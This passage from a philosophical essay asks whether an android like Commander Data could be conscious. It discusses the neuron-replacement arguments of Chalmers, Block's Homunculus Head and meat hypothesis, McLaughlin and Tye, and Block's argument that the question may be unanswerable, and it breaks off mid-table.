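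Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same information from the back after the switch, it would not be surprising if introspection missed a real change in experience. The description of the case guarantees that the patient will not notice, whether or not the apple changes colour for him, so we would learn little from performing the operation. Chalmers predicts that he would report an unchanging red and become more convinced of his view, but he would give that report even if he were wrong.

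The argument therefore rests on the principle that an attentive, rational person can notice a large change in their experience. Chalmers defends this principle by pointing out that molecules in our brains change all the time while our neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience could change without our noticing, the colours we experience might be switching back and forth now. This resembles Shoemaker's worry, to which a biological theory of consciousness offers an answer. If experience depends on a certain kind of oscillation in living tissue, replacing a few molecules will not disturb that oscillation, but replacing the tissue with chips might.

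Chalmers admits that his argument has some gaps, since someone might not notice a very slight change of shade or a change at the edge of their vision. He also keeps the replaced part small because switching half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. But he thinks it would be odd if experience depended on materials only in these cases.

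Even if both arguments succeed, they don't settle what consciousness is. Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism because, on this view, any system with the right organization is conscious, but consciousness may be more than that organization. Phenomenal realists and some dualists can accept this.

### From silicon neurons to Commander Data

Robot and Data both have silicon brains, but Chalmers's principle applies only to Robot, whose chips each do the job of one human neuron. Data's chips need not correspond to our neurons or to any larger parts of our brains. He also need not obey the Weber-Fechner law, so he may not even share all our behavioral dispositions. Chalmers allows that a level of organization coarser than neurons might be enough, so his argument may extend to some psychofunctional isomorphs. But Data need only match us at the level of common-sense psychology,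 which is far coarser.

We could try to extend the argument to Data by replacing larger parts of the brain. But common sense covers only how pain affects belief and behaviour, not which part of the brain realizes pain or what signals that part exchanges with its neighbours. A circuit taken from Data might therefore not fit anywhere in a human brain. This is a serious obstacle for the switching argument, which needs a backup circuit that affects the rest of the brain exactly as the original does. Switching the whole brain at once would avoid the problem, but it might create a new person, which Chalmers wants to avoid.

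The fading argument is more promising. Engineers could first turn a human into Robot and then redesign Robot in small steps until it had Data's circuits, preserving the common-sense pattern of causes at every step. Each being in the series would still believe that it saw bright uniforms and had a throbbing headache. If Data felt nothing, then either experience would vanish suddenly at some step, or some being in the series would, like Joe, be badly wrong about its own experience.

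Such a series may not exist, because a design halfway between two very different machines may not work. Even if it exists, the argument is weaker than before. Chalmers could tell Searle that there was no room for new thoughts because the organization had not changed, but here it does change, below the level that common sense describes. Chalmers also accepts that experience fades when people fall asleep, because their brains then function differently. A psychofunctionalist could likewise say that experience is lost along the series that leads to Data because the changes remove some process that only a scientific psychology would describe.

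The argument must then rely on the claim that any being with our common-sense organization is roughly right about its own experience. Anyone who accepts that claim can apply it directly to Data, who believes that he is in pain, without imagining surgeons who replace neurons. The neuron-replacement argument therefore adds little to Shoemaker's case that a merely superficial isomorph would be conscious, though it gives us some reason to think that a very detailed copy of a human brain would be.

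### Like effects and like causes

A simpler argument, which Block considers as an objection to his own view, does not require Data's parts to match ours. When we burn a hand, the pain is part of why we pull it away and call for help. Data does the same, and the states that lead him to do so are connected in the same ways as ours. Since like effects have like causes, the objector argues, feelings must help cause his behaviour too. The objector adds that anyone who rejects this inference must think that feelings make no difference to what we do.

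Block replies with the example of two computers that perform the same computations, one electronic and the other hydraulic. Fluid does in the hydraulic computer what electricity does in the electronic one. The fluid is essential, since the hydraulic computer would stop without it. But we can't infer that the electronic computer also contains fluid, or that the fluid does nothing in the hydraulic computer because the electronic one works without it. In the same way, our feelings could be essential to our behaviour while Data's behaviour had some other cause.

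This is a good answer to the charge that Block must treat feelings as idle. It also shows that the inference from like effects to like causes is not safe in general. But the two computers share more than their outputs. If the hydraulic one adds seven and five on its way to an answer, so does the electronic one. A functionalist will say that pain is like the addition, which both machines perform, and a biological theorist will say that it is like the fluid, which only one of them has. The example doesn't settle which of them is right, so although it helps us understand how Data could lack feelings, it gives us no reason to think that he does lack them.

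The argument would be stronger if feelings did something that no unfelt state could do. In *A Role for Qualia*, Rapaport (2022) suggests that they make choice possible. A driver who sees a red traffic light can decide whether to stop. Rapaport thinks that if infrared light affected the driver's behaviour without causing any experience, the driver would simply react, with no opportunity to choose otherwise. He infers that a complete zombie would have no free will, which suggests that a being who can choose must have experiences.

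But the driver can also use the light he sees in deciding what to do, whereas the infrared light bypasses his deliberation. That difference alone may explain why he has no choice about how he reacts to the infrared light. Data's counterpart of seeing red feeds into his deliberation just as seeing red feeds into ours, so he can consider whether to stop at the light even if it does not look like anything to him.

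We could treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. When a neighbour cries out after a burn, we can reasonably suppose that they feel what we feel, partly because their brain works the same way as ours. We know that Data's cries have different physical causes, so the same inference about him loses much of its support. Having a physical explanation for his cries does not show that he feels nothing, because a naturalist expects one for ours too.

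Block also leaves open what Data's designer was trying to do. If the designer copied human responses to injury, human pain helps explain why Data cries out, whether or not Data feels pain.

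## Arguments that it takes more than the causal roles

In 1978 Block imagined a human-looking body that a billion people operate by radio. Philosophers call the case Homunculus Head because in the first version the operators are little men, or homunculi, inside the skull. Block meant it only to raise a doubt about functionalism, but others have since argued that we have good reason to deny that such a body, or Data, feels anything.

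### A body run by a billion people

Nerves from the body's sense organs send radio signals to people all over China, which Block chose because it had a billion inhabitants. Satellites display a letter that everyone can see and that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each person follows one rule. For example, if the letter is G and signal 17 comes in, one person might have to transmit signal 191 to the body and change the letter to M. Together, the rules describe how you would respond to any input in any state, so the body behaves as you would.

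Block thinks such a system could perhaps run for an hour. During that hour it would have your organization, because it would also have responded as you would to inputs it didn't receive. It might be very slow, but we could in principle meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. A flood on the Yangtze might disrupt the system without disrupting you, but the system could still have had your organization before the flood, just as a computer stopped by a bomb was running its program before the bomb went off.

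Suppose functionalists identify a feeling, Q, with a state S that the rules define. Homunculus Head is in S whenever you would be. If there is nothing it is like to be Homunculus Head, it is in S without having Q, so Q and S are different. Any doubt about whether Homunculus Head has feelings is therefore also a doubt about functionalism.

How closely the system matches you determines which kind of functionalism is in doubt. If it is only a superficial isomorph and feels nothing, then superficialism is false, and so is the deflationist analysis of "pain" in terms of its common-sense role. Psychofunctionalism could still be true, because the system may lack the processes that psychofunctionalists think feelings consist of.

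The crowd tests psychofunctionalism only if it copies those processes as well. Block supposes that psychologists explain the mind by breaking it down into simple operations, such as fetching items from a list or checking whether two items match. Each person in the crowd performs one of these operations, so that every true psychological theory about us is also true of the system. Block accepts that such a system would have some mental states. If remembering something means having a sentence-like record of it in storage, and someone in the crowd has stored that record, then the system remembers it.

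Feelings seem different to Block because of where psychological explanation stops. A programmer can explain how a simple computer multiplies by showing how its program does it by adding and subtracting one. But explaining how the computer adds one requires a wiring diagram, and the program would work just as well with different wiring. Psychologists similarly leave the mechanisms of their simplest operations to physiologists. Block could find nothing in the psychology of his day that explained why any of these operations should feel like something. Doubting that the second Homunculus Head has feelings therefore means doubting that psychology can describe what feelings are.

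### People smaller than electrons

Homunculus Head is made of people who have feelings, but Block tells another story to show that this can't be the whole reason it seems to have none of its own. People much smaller than our elementary particles live in a distant part of the universe. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them just as those particles move, producing substances with all the chemical properties of carbon and oxygen. You settle there without knowing this, eat food grown from these substances and breathe them in. After a few years, you consist mostly of these crewed spaceships.

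Block thinks you would feel pain as you did before. The electrochemical mechanisms of your synapses, the junctions between neurons, would still work the same way, and as far as anyone knows, changes that leave those mechanisms alone do not affect the mind. You would differ from your old self only in your microphysics. Homunculus Head differs from you in its physiology and, if it is only a superficial isomorph, in its psychology too. Block suggests that our intuitions about the two cases differ because we assume, reasonably, that the mind depends on psychology, physiology or both.

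The story also counts against Putnam's proposal that nothing can feel pain if it is made of parts that are themselves organized like a pain-feeling creature. Even if the rule covers only parts crucial to the organization of the whole, it implies that you stopped feeling pain when the spaceships took over. Block therefore rejects it as a condition for feeling pain, though he later used it in his description of Data.

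### How much the intuition is worth

Block's argument relies only partly on the intuition that a crowd could not be in pain. He points out that people once found it equally obvious that the Earth does not move. He also admits that no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of feeling, "least of all a brain". We can ignore this doubt about brains because we know we have both brains and feelings, but we have no such knowledge about crowds.

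Someone could ask Block what he would say if an X-ray showed thousands of trained fleas following the rules inside his head. He compares this to asking a man who doubts that God exists what he would say if he himself turned out to be God. Block has feelings, so if he turned out to be full of fleas, at least one such creature would have feelings. If he doubts that such creatures have feelings, he must therefore also doubt that he is one.

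To turn a doubt about functionalism into a reason for rejecting it, Block uses the principle that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away and no good reason to believe the doctrine. He therefore has to show that the arguments for functionalism are poor. One of them starts from the common-sense links between mental states and concludes that causal roles define those states. Block replies that even if pain is by definition the cause of worry, and worry is by definition the effect of pain, it doesn't follow that pain is by definition the cause of something or other. Someone can therefore accept every platitude about pain and still deny that their Ramsified version, with the mental words removed, defines pain.

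Phillips argues that Block's grounds do not favour a biological theory over a psychological one. Physiologists, like psychologists, can't explain why anything feels like something, as Block himself has said. Block can reply that we know beings with brains have feelings. But we also know that beings that process information have feelings, and that beings made of elementary particles do. Phillips asks why we should appeal to this kind of knowledge at the biological level rather than another. He suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the evidence, which would favour psychofunctionalism.

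Phillips also raises the possibility that no science will tell us what consciousness is. Wit is real, but someone who doubted that facts about information processing could explain why a remark was witty would hardly expect facts about neurotransmitters to explain it. These are good objections to treating Homunculus Head as evidence for a biological account of consciousness, but the example still challenges the assumption that the common-sense causal roles are enough.

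### Whether likeness of function is evidence of feeling

Brian McLaughlin thinks we can do more than doubt whether Data is conscious. He identifies types of experience with types of brain state. Closer To Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism* summarises this as the view that consciousness depends on its physical substrate and not only on functional organization. In a 2003 response to Block, McLaughlin argued that a being's functional similarity to us is evidence that it has feelings because it is evidence that the being is physically like us. That evidence loses its force when we learn that the being's physical makeup is quite different.

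Similarly, a banknote's appearance is good evidence that it is genuine, because notes that look right have usually come from the central bank's press. But once you learn that a note came from a printer in somebody's garage, even a perfect appearance gives you no reason to think it is genuine.

We can state the argument in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that a being is conscious, F the claim that it functions as we do, and P the claim that it is physically like us in the relevant respects. If F supports C only by supporting P, then F makes no difference once we know that P is false:

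Pr(C | F and not-P) = Pr(C | not-P)

Data functions as we do, but Block describes him as physically unlike us in the relevant respects. If the equation is true, Data's words, his actions and the connections among his inner states give us no reason to think he is conscious.

McLaughlin's examples of a robot baby and a robot rabbit help separate the two kinds of evidence. We are confident that a real rabbit can feel pain. A robot that behaved like a rabbit, and had inner states with the same causal roles, would function as much like us as the rabbit does, yet most of us would be far less confident that it could feel pain. The same is true of a newborn and a robot that cries, sucks and sleeps as newborns do. The body's physical makeup seems to make the difference. McLaughlin's senile paralytic, the paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease mentioned earlier, is the opposite case, with a human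 brain but much less of the usual causal organization.

These examples show that physical makeup strongly affects our judgments, but they don't show that function is irrelevant in its own right. Rabbits and newborns share little of the causal pattern that common sense ascribes to adults, so a robot version of either would provide only weak functional evidence of consciousness. Data shares the whole pattern, including the similarities he finds among colours. Someone could therefore reasonably ignore a robot rabbit's squeal and still hesitate to conclude that Data isn't conscious.

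McLaughlin's 2019 chapter "Could an Android Be Sentient?" adds an argument that could answer this objection. According to Phillips, McLaughlin claims that we could have a positive reason to generalise from our own case to Data's only if superficialism were true. If consciousness just is the organization we share with Data, then F supports C directly and the equation above is false. But McLaughlin thinks superficialism is false, and concludes that Data's radically different makeup gives us a basic reason to deny that he is conscious.

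For this to work, McLaughlin has to show that superficialism is false or at least very unlikely, not just that nobody has established it. If superficialism is true, Data is conscious, so someone who gives superficialism a one in five chance of being true after hearing all about Data must give Data at least a one in five chance of being conscious. Function might also give rise to feeling in other ways, such as through the law of nature that Chalmers defends, although his law covers only organization much finer than the kind we share with Data.

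### Feeling without the usual role

Phillips reports two reasons that McLaughlin gives against superficialism. The first is that a Homunculus Head that is a superficial isomorph has no feelings. McLaughlin warns that our automatic judgments make us see minds wherever something moves like an animal or seems to have a face. Phillips replies that we also err in the other direction, since people readily deny the humanity of those who seem very different from them. Homunculus Head, a billion people with radios, is about as different from an ordinary person as anything could be, so our reluctance to ascribe feelings to it may be a bias too.

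Block also rejects McLaughlin's use of the example, and in his reply he denies that we have any conception of how to find out that such a system is conscious. But elsewhere in the same volume he tells Michael Tye that Homunculus Head has no experiences, since it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie them. Phillips calls him ambivalent. Perhaps Block favors a biological theory but does not think he could prove it to someone inclined to reject it. If so, he cannot use Homunculus Head to refute superficialism without first giving independent grounds for the biological theory.

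McLaughlin's second reason is that people sometimes have feelings when the corresponding causal role is missing. Patients with total locked-in syndrome, and those who wake during surgery while drugs keep them from moving, can be in pain without wincing, groaning or calling for help. If pain were the same thing as the role property, pain could not occur without the role.

These patients' pain is still linked to their other mental states, but McLaughlin answers that in many other cases even those links are sparse. One of his examples is a newborn whose autonomic system has entirely shut down. Phillips doubts that we have reliable intuitions about what such a baby feels. Patients with less of the role left would be stronger examples, but we are also less certain that they feel anything.

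Superficialists can also appeal to Shoemaker's notion of paradigmatic embodiment. On this notion, a paralysed patient's brain has the right organization if it could control a working body without being changed. Block discussed the proposal in 1978 using an imaginary business that removes people's brains for cleaning and keeps them linked to their bodies by radio. If an accident destroys a customer's body while the brain is away, the brain no longer causes any behaviour, but it may still think and feel. Shoemaker regards such a brain as an amputee who has lost the whole body except the brain.

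In 1978 Block found this proposal very promising but saw a problem with it. Common sense doesn't tell us which brains could control a normal body without internal changes, so anyone who adopts the proposal has to rely on science and has in effect become a psychofunctionalist. In his reply to McLaughlin, he offers the same proposal as an answer to cases of feeling without the causal role. Relying on science seems less of a problem there, because a superficialist is making an empirical claim about what consciousness is and can use science to find out who has the right organization. A deflationist, who analyses the meaning of "pain", cannot wait for neurologists to complete the analysis.

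The proposal still does not cover the senile paralytic. A superficialist could reply that a remnant of the pattern is enough for simple sensations. But the smaller the remnant, the more easily a simple machine could have it too, and few people want to ascribe pain to such a machine. The case is therefore a problem for superficialism, as are discoveries about effects of pain that are not part of common sense.

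Even if superficialism is false, it doesn't follow that Data feels nothing. The patients show at most that someone can have feelings without the full role, whereas the question about Data is whether someone can have the full role without feelings. Without superficialism, McLaughlin can say that we have no reason to think Data is conscious. But he needs a further argument to give us a reason to think Data is not conscious, because a different makeup might also produce feelings.

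### Whether a being's history matters

Tye compares three beings in his 2019 chapter "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips". He thinks that Homunculus Head, which is assembled from a crowd of people, feels nothing, but that you would go on having feelings if tiny spaceships gradually replaced your particles, or if surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with silicon chips. As Phillips reports the argument, Tye infers that the best explanation is a difference in the beings' histories, since the other two began as ordinary conscious humans and changed step by step.

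Tye is confident that Homunculus Head has no feelings because he thinks it is essentially like a large corporation. In his view, Apple and Google literally have mental states but have feelings only metaphorically. He adds that nobody would object if someone flayed the artificial body while the system was running, that it would hardly be tragic if the body fell into a coma, and that dismantling the system after an hour would not be wrong. But these moral judgments can't independently support his view. Flaying the system would be terrible if it could suffer, so anyone unsure whether it can suffer should also be unsure whether flaying it is harmless.

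Block complains that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point in his discussion of the silicon chips, and counts ten uses of "plausible" and related words. Tye shares Chalmers's view that people could not be massively wrong about their own experience. Block finds a "useful corrective" to this idea in studies of the patients mentioned earlier, who sincerely deny their paralysis.

Whether Tye needs history to explain his verdicts depends on what kind of isomorph his Homunculus Head is, which, as Phillips complains, he leaves unclear. Suppose each theory below gives a complete account of which beings have experiences like ours. The verdicts would then be as follows:

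| Being | Superficialism | Psychofunctionalism | A theory that requires our neural biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homunculus Head as a merely superficial isomorph | Conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Homunculus Head as a psychofunctional isomorph | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| A person made of tiny spaceships | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| A person with a chip in place of each neuron | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |

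Tye judges that the crowd is not conscious and that both people are. If his crowd is only a superficial isomorph, as the comparison with a corporation suggests, psychofunctionalism implies the same without any reference to history. But Tye later has each member of the crowd correspond to a neuron and has the crowd reproduce the human visual system, which suggests that it is a psychofunctional isomorph. Psychofunctionalism then implies that the crowd is conscious, which Tye denies, so he does need another explanation. The comparison with a corporation is now much weaker, however, because no corporation is organized remotely like a human brain, and it is harder to be sure that the crowd feels nothing.

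Explaining the difference by history also has an odd consequence. Two silicon brains could be alike in every chip and connection, even though one came from slow replacement in a human head and an engineer built the other on a workbench last week. If history makes the difference Tye thinks it does, the first could be in agony while the second felt nothing, although their present states were the same. Data would be in the same position as the second, because his brain was never human. Many people will find it easier to believe that what you feel now depends on what is happening in you now.

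Phillips has a more general worry about arguing from such cases, which is that a story can be easy to follow even if what it describes is impossible, like the teleportation and time travel in *Star Trek*. Block's examples also depend partly on facts that we learn by investigation, such as the fact that our feelings depend on our brains. Phillips suggests treating these examples as invitations to do experiments. Block himself has increasingly turned from science fiction to neuroscience.

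### Meat machines

In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (published online in 2025 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026), Block looks for biological evidence against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever performs them. He thinks its defenders have neglected the possibility that consciousness also depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out the computations in animals, which he calls the meat hypothesis. John Searle had earlier attributed consciousness to special causal powers of the brain, and Block tries to work out what the relevant mechanisms could be.

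The paper relies on the distinction between a role and its realizer, which Block now illustrates with fragility instead of sleeping pills. Glass is fragile because its molecules have no regular arrangement, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. Block calls the mechanisms that realize a computation "subcomputational". He argues that even if they perform smaller computations of their own, at some lower level there must be something that is not a computation, unless the universe itself consists of information.

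The fragility example explains the distinction but does not support the meat hypothesis. Glass and cast iron are both really fragile, even though their structures differ, because being fragile just is having the role. Functionalists believe that being conscious is also just having a role. Block needs a reason to think that consciousness is more like the structure of the glass than like its fragility.

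Block looks for support in the evolution of nervous systems. In most animals, neurons signal to each other electrochemically. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and makes it release chemicals, which cross a gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Biologists have long debated whether the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree is that of sponges, which have no nervous system, or comb jellies, a group of transparent sea animals. Block draws on genetic evidence published in 2023 that favours comb jellies, whose nervous system he describes as purely electrical except where it connects with the senses. Every animal that seems a plausible candidate for consciousness, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical nervous system.

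This pattern might mean that consciousness needs electrochemical processing. But electrochemical systems might simply be better at computing, which would explain why animals that have them behave in more complex ways. Block considers this explanation at length. In living brains, chemical synapses seem to be necessary for learning and for much of the inhibition by which one neuron keeps another from firing, although he acknowledges that some electrical synapses can inhibit too. He leaves open whether chemistry matters to consciousness only because it makes these functions possible.

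The evidence seems weak for two further reasons. We judge which animals might be conscious largely by how they behave, so we would expect the candidates to have the kind of nervous system that makes complex behaviour possible. And insects and mammals inherited electrochemical signalling from common ancestors, so their millions of species are not millions of independent confirmations. Unlike the Homunculus Head thought experiment, though, the evidence does identify a specific physical difference to investigate.

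Block's most specific suggestion is that consciousness may involve changes in the mixture of ions, or electrically charged atoms, in the fluid between neurons. He thinks ions other than the sodium, potassium and calcium in our brains might also work. On this view, the kind of mechanism matters, and an artificial system with the same kind might be conscious. But Block describes Data as sharing no such mechanism with us. Some who reject computational functionalism tie consciousness less closely to our biology. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, for example, describes Anil Seth's proposal of "substrate flexibility" as an intermediate position.

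Functionalists can object that their theory is simpler because it requires only the right organization, while the meat hypothesis may also require the right biology. This objection depends on treating what consciousness does and what it is as the same thing. Block replies that the simplicity is illusory if something other than biology can do what consciousness does, because we could still ask whether that other thing was conscious or only did the same job.

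The reply shows that functionalists can't win on simplicity alone, since simplicity favors their theory only if it leaves nothing out, but it doesn't show that the theory does leave something out. Functionalists will say that whatever fills all the causal roles is conscious, just as whatever breaks easily is fragile. Scientists accept an extra condition when it explains something that the simpler theory can't, and Block admits that we would need a breakthrough to understand why biology would matter. He adds that people who don't see the need for a breakthrough are less likely to make one.

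Block's conclusion about present AI systems depends on whether we judge by computational roles or biological realizers. If we judge by roles, the most sophisticated systems are stronger candidates for consciousness than insects or simpler animals, but judging by realizers reverses that ranking and makes the AI systems weak candidates. He thinks that most leading theories of consciousness are "meat-neutral", in that they ignore the realizers without arguing that this is safe, and that we therefore cannot infer that a machine is conscious just because it satisfies one of them. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists him among those who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all. Block himself calls his argument against it "speculative" in the title of a 2026 commentary. Computational functionalism could also be true without any present system being conscious, because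 those systems might perform the wrong computations. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accordingly separates objections to computational functionalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines.

*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), posted soon afterwards on the personal blog SelfAwarePatterns, gives a functionalist reply. The blogger sums up his own reaction, and that of the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, as "Where's the mechanism?" On this view, any realizer has causes and effects of its own, so it also plays a role at a lower level, and the dispute is about which level of organization matters. If a chemical affects behaviour by changing which neurons fire, then a different device that changed the firing in the same way would play the same role. If the chemical contributes to experience without affecting behaviour, it is hard to see how a scientist could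 test for that contribution. In the comments, he compares brains to muscles, which need elaborate molecular machinery to pull a load even though engines have pulled loads for centuries without it.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel raises two related challenges to biological views. First, he argues that it would be parochial to insist that every conscious being must have our chemistry, and that anyone who allows some variety but excludes computer chips needs to explain why that difference matters when others do not. Second, on some versions of the view, two systems could be alike in every psychologically important respect and yet only one be conscious. Consciousness would then have no important psychological role of its own, which is hard to accept if we think that feelings affect how we think and choose.

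Block partly answers the second challenge with his example of the hydraulic and electronic computers. Consciousness could play an important causal role in us even if something else played that role in another system. The blogger's point about levels is harder for him to answer, but it does little to support the view that Data is conscious. Suppose consciousness is a matter of organization at the level where ions move between cells. A kind of functionalism would then be true, and a machine that copied those movements closely enough could be conscious. But Data copies only the pattern that common sense describes, so he would still lack the relevant organization.

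## Block's argument that we cannot tell

Block leans towards a biological theory of consciousness, but he does not think this entitles him to say that Data feels nothing. In his 2002 paper, he argues that we have no idea how anyone could find out whether Data feels anything. His argument applies only to phenomenal realists who are also naturalists, accept notions such as folk psychology, and are not sceptics about other minds. They take it for granted that humans and bats are conscious and that rocks and laptops are not.

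Someone who rejects any of these assumptions can avoid the conclusion. A deflationist can even use the argument against phenomenal realism, by saying that a view is suspect if it implies that we can never tell whether Data is in pain.

The argument has four premises:

1. We have no reason to think that a merely superficial isomorph of us is impossible.
2. Superficial functional equivalence to us is a reason to think a being conscious, but further discoveries can cancel that reason.
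3. A fundamentally different physical makeup is not, by itself, a ground for rational belief that a being lacks consciousness.
4. We have no conception of what would be a ground for rational belief, either way, about a being like Data.

### Whether there could be such a being

Block sees no reason to expect that all possible beings with our common-sense organization share a deep physical property that nothing else has. He also sees no reason to think that we could not find or build a being like Data. In 1972 he and Fodor claimed that there was empirical evidence that different physical systems could have our functional organization. Here he claims only that we have no reason to doubt it.

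This is hard to dispute at present. If someone discovered a law of nature that ruled Data out, we could stop asking whether he was conscious. Block can accept this because his conclusion is also about what we can conceive of now.

### How a reason can lose its force

If a being's states have the same causes and effects as ours, we have some reason to think it is conscious. Block expects little disagreement about this. His more controversial claim is that other discoveries could take this reason away even if we remained certain that the being matches us functionally. Everyone accepts the weaker claim that we can lose a reason to think something is conscious when we learn that it is not functionally like us. For example, if we hear English sentences coming from behind a door, we have a reason to think that someone conscious is in the room, but we lose it if we open the door and find a recording.

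In his example, Block supposes that conscious and unconscious processes in the human brain differ in kind and not just in complexity. The unconscious ones include those that regulate body temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar, which can continue in someone in an irreversible vegetative coma. Suppose we examine an isomorph and find that all its brain states are of types that underlie only unconscious processes in us. The state that plays the role of pain in the isomorph, for instance, is the one that regulates the pituitary gland in us. Block thinks this would cancel, or at least weaken, our reason for thinking that the isomorph felt pain, though it would not prove that it felt nothing.

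A deflationist will still say that the isomorph is in pain, and that the gland controlled by a state of the same type in us is only a curiosity. The example can persuade only people who think that feeling might depend on the realizer. But even phenomenal realists who suspect, but are not certain, that consciousness is the organization we share with the isomorph should become less confident that the isomorph feels anything.

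Data, as described, has no such overlap with our unconscious processes, but his brain is still fundamentally unlike ours. Block thinks that people who met Data would reasonably be sure he was conscious, but would lose their reason for believing it when they found out he was not human.

### Reasons and grounds

Block uses "ground of rational belief" to mean something stronger than a reason for believing and weaker than rational certainty. Knowledge requires a ground but not certainty. For example, a dark cloud at breakfast is a reason to believe that it will rain, but few people would say they knew it would. Someone who later hears drops on the roof has a ground for believing that it is raining, even though a neighbour's hose could conceivably be making the noise.

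Block denies that Data's silicon brain is a ground for thinking that Data feels nothing, but not that it is a reason. McLaughlin thinks Data's makeup gives us a basic reason to deny that Data is conscious. McLaughlin could therefore accept the third premise, unless he also thinks this reason is strong enough for knowledge.

It is hard to see how we could find out whether Data is conscious. Every being we are sure is conscious has a brain made of living cells, but we have never been able to check a being of any other sort. Similarly, someone who had seen only pendulum clocks might doubt that a watch without a pendulum could keep time. They would have a reason for doubt without knowing they were right, but they could find out by comparing the watch with the sun. Nobody has suggested an equally simple check for Data.

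Block imagines someone objecting at Data's trial that silicon machinery of the kind we know is plainly not conscious, and that we are inclined to think Data is conscious only because we see human qualities in anything that acts like a person. The objector must admit that Data is conscious according to some theories, and that nobody has evidence against them. The objector ignores these theories only because nobody can conceive of how we could know them to be true. Data could reply that this ignorance does not show that he is a zombie, and that he has no idea how to find out whether his accusers are conscious either.

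This reply seems right. If we would believe that Data was conscious whether or not he was, our inclination to think so is poor evidence that he is conscious, but that doesn't make it evidence that he isn't.

### No idea what the evidence would be

Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested the term "meta-inaccessible" for the question of Data's consciousness. A question is meta-inaccessible if we have no evidence on it and no idea what such evidence could be. We may never know how many coins Julius Caesar was carrying when he died, but that question is not meta-inaccessible, because we know what would count as evidence, such as a reliable list of his belongings.

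Block does not prove that we cannot tell whether Data is conscious. He says that nothing leading up to the fourth premise is something he is "happy to think of as an argument for it", and hopes that readers will find it obvious. This premise already contains his conclusion about what we can know, so the other three mainly prepare the reader to accept it. He also allows that the premise may not always be true. Colin McGinn holds that we can already tell that such knowledge is beyond us, whereas Block claims only that nobody currently has even a speculative idea of what evidence would be good enough.

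Block does explain why such evidence is hard to imagine. A science of consciousness has to begin with beings we already know are conscious, namely humans and animals with similar brains. If scientists discovered that human experience is a certain kind of oscillation, they could recognise experience in a silicon creature that had the same oscillation. But to cover creatures without it, they would need a theory based partly on those creatures, and they could not develop one without already knowing whether the creatures were conscious.

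Balog makes a similar point more precisely. She imagines that a human experience always occurs with a neural state, N, and with two functional states that N realizes, F₁ and F₂. Only humans can be in N. Fish can also be in F₁, and humans, fish and robots can all be in F₂. If the experience is N, only humans have it, but if it is F₂, some robots have it too. We cannot find out which it is by studying humans, because anyone in N is also in F₁ and F₂.

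Studies of humans can still eliminate some candidates. If people are sometimes in F₁ without having the experience, the experience is not F₁. Balog expects brain research to narrow the range considerably, but she doubts it will leave only one state. She admits that this is ultimately an empirical matter, which depends on whether N is the only realizer in humans of some of the functional states.

Replacing N with a silicon device that kept a patient in F₂ would not help us decide between the candidates. Like Chalmers's patient with two circuits, this patient would say that nothing had changed, whether or not the experience was still there.

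### Why the question remains open

If we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, we might wonder why to take that possibility more seriously than the possibility that a toaster is conscious. Block answers by appealing to the inner ordering of colours that Data shares with us. We can represent much of this ordering as a solid figure in which a colour's position depends on its hue, lightness and vividness. Our colour experiences are also alike at different levels of generality. For instance, seeing crimson is a way of seeing red, and seeing red is a way of seeing a colour.

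Each of us knows this structure as an arrangement of our own experiences. Block thinks we therefore have to take seriously the possibility that a being with a matching structure also knows it through its own experiences.

A matching structure is not very strong evidence, however. Photo-editing software can store colours as coordinates in a system whose distances roughly match the differences people see, and hardly anyone thinks the software sees them. Data's ordering has many more effects, since it influences what he notices, remembers and says. This makes him a better candidate for consciousness than the software, but doesn't tell us whether his inner states feel like anything. Block uses the comparison only to show that the question is open, and it is strong enough to show that.

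### Seeing through Data's eyes

The fourth premise is that nobody has any idea what the evidence could be, so a single good proposal would refute it. One proposal is to connect my brain to Data's. If I then had the experience of seeing through his eyes, this might seem to show that he has visual experiences. Block replies that it may be some evidence but is not a ground for rational belief, because my brain might supply whatever his lacks. In a somewhat similar way, a cochlear implant allows a deaf person to hear by sending signals to the auditory nerve, but the implant itself presumably hears nothing.

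A more careful experiment might prevent my brain from supplying whatever Data's circuits lack. Surgeons could switch off my own visual areas, so that only Data's circuits processed what his eyes took in. If I still said that I saw the room, this would be better evidence that his circuits can support experience than the simple link provides. But those circuits would then be part of what causes me to say it. Someone who doubts that they can support experience could say that I was mistaken, like a blind person with Anton's syndrome who claims to see. Whether this is believable depends on how wrong people can be about their own experience, which is also what Chalmers and his critics disagree about.

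### Laws of consciousness

Another proposal is to discover the laws that human consciousness obeys and see whether Data's corresponding states obey them. Block says Barry Smith persuaded him to take this proposal more seriously, but he replies that Data cannot share all our laws, because his brain works on different principles. Two computers that carry out the same computations in different materials will differ in speed, in how they break down, and in how they respond to humidity or magnetic fields. So we could find at most that Data shares some of our laws, and we would have to decide whether the others are laws of consciousness or only laws of its human realizer.

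Block's example is a law about how strong a stimulus feels. All human senses obey a power law, on which felt intensity, as people report it, is proportional to the intensity of the stimulus raised to a fixed exponent:

felt intensity = k × (stimulus intensity)ᵃ

The exponent a differs between the senses, and k depends on the units. The law holds for how bright a light looks, how full the mouth feels when it contains wads of paper, and how painful labour contractions feel relative to their size.

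Suppose, for simplicity, that the exponent for brightness is one half, so four times as much light looks twice as bright to a person. Common sense does not include this exact relation, so Data can depart from it. Suppose his rating instead goes up by one each time the light becomes four times as strong.

| Light energy | Person's brightness rating | Data's brightness rating |
|---|---|---|
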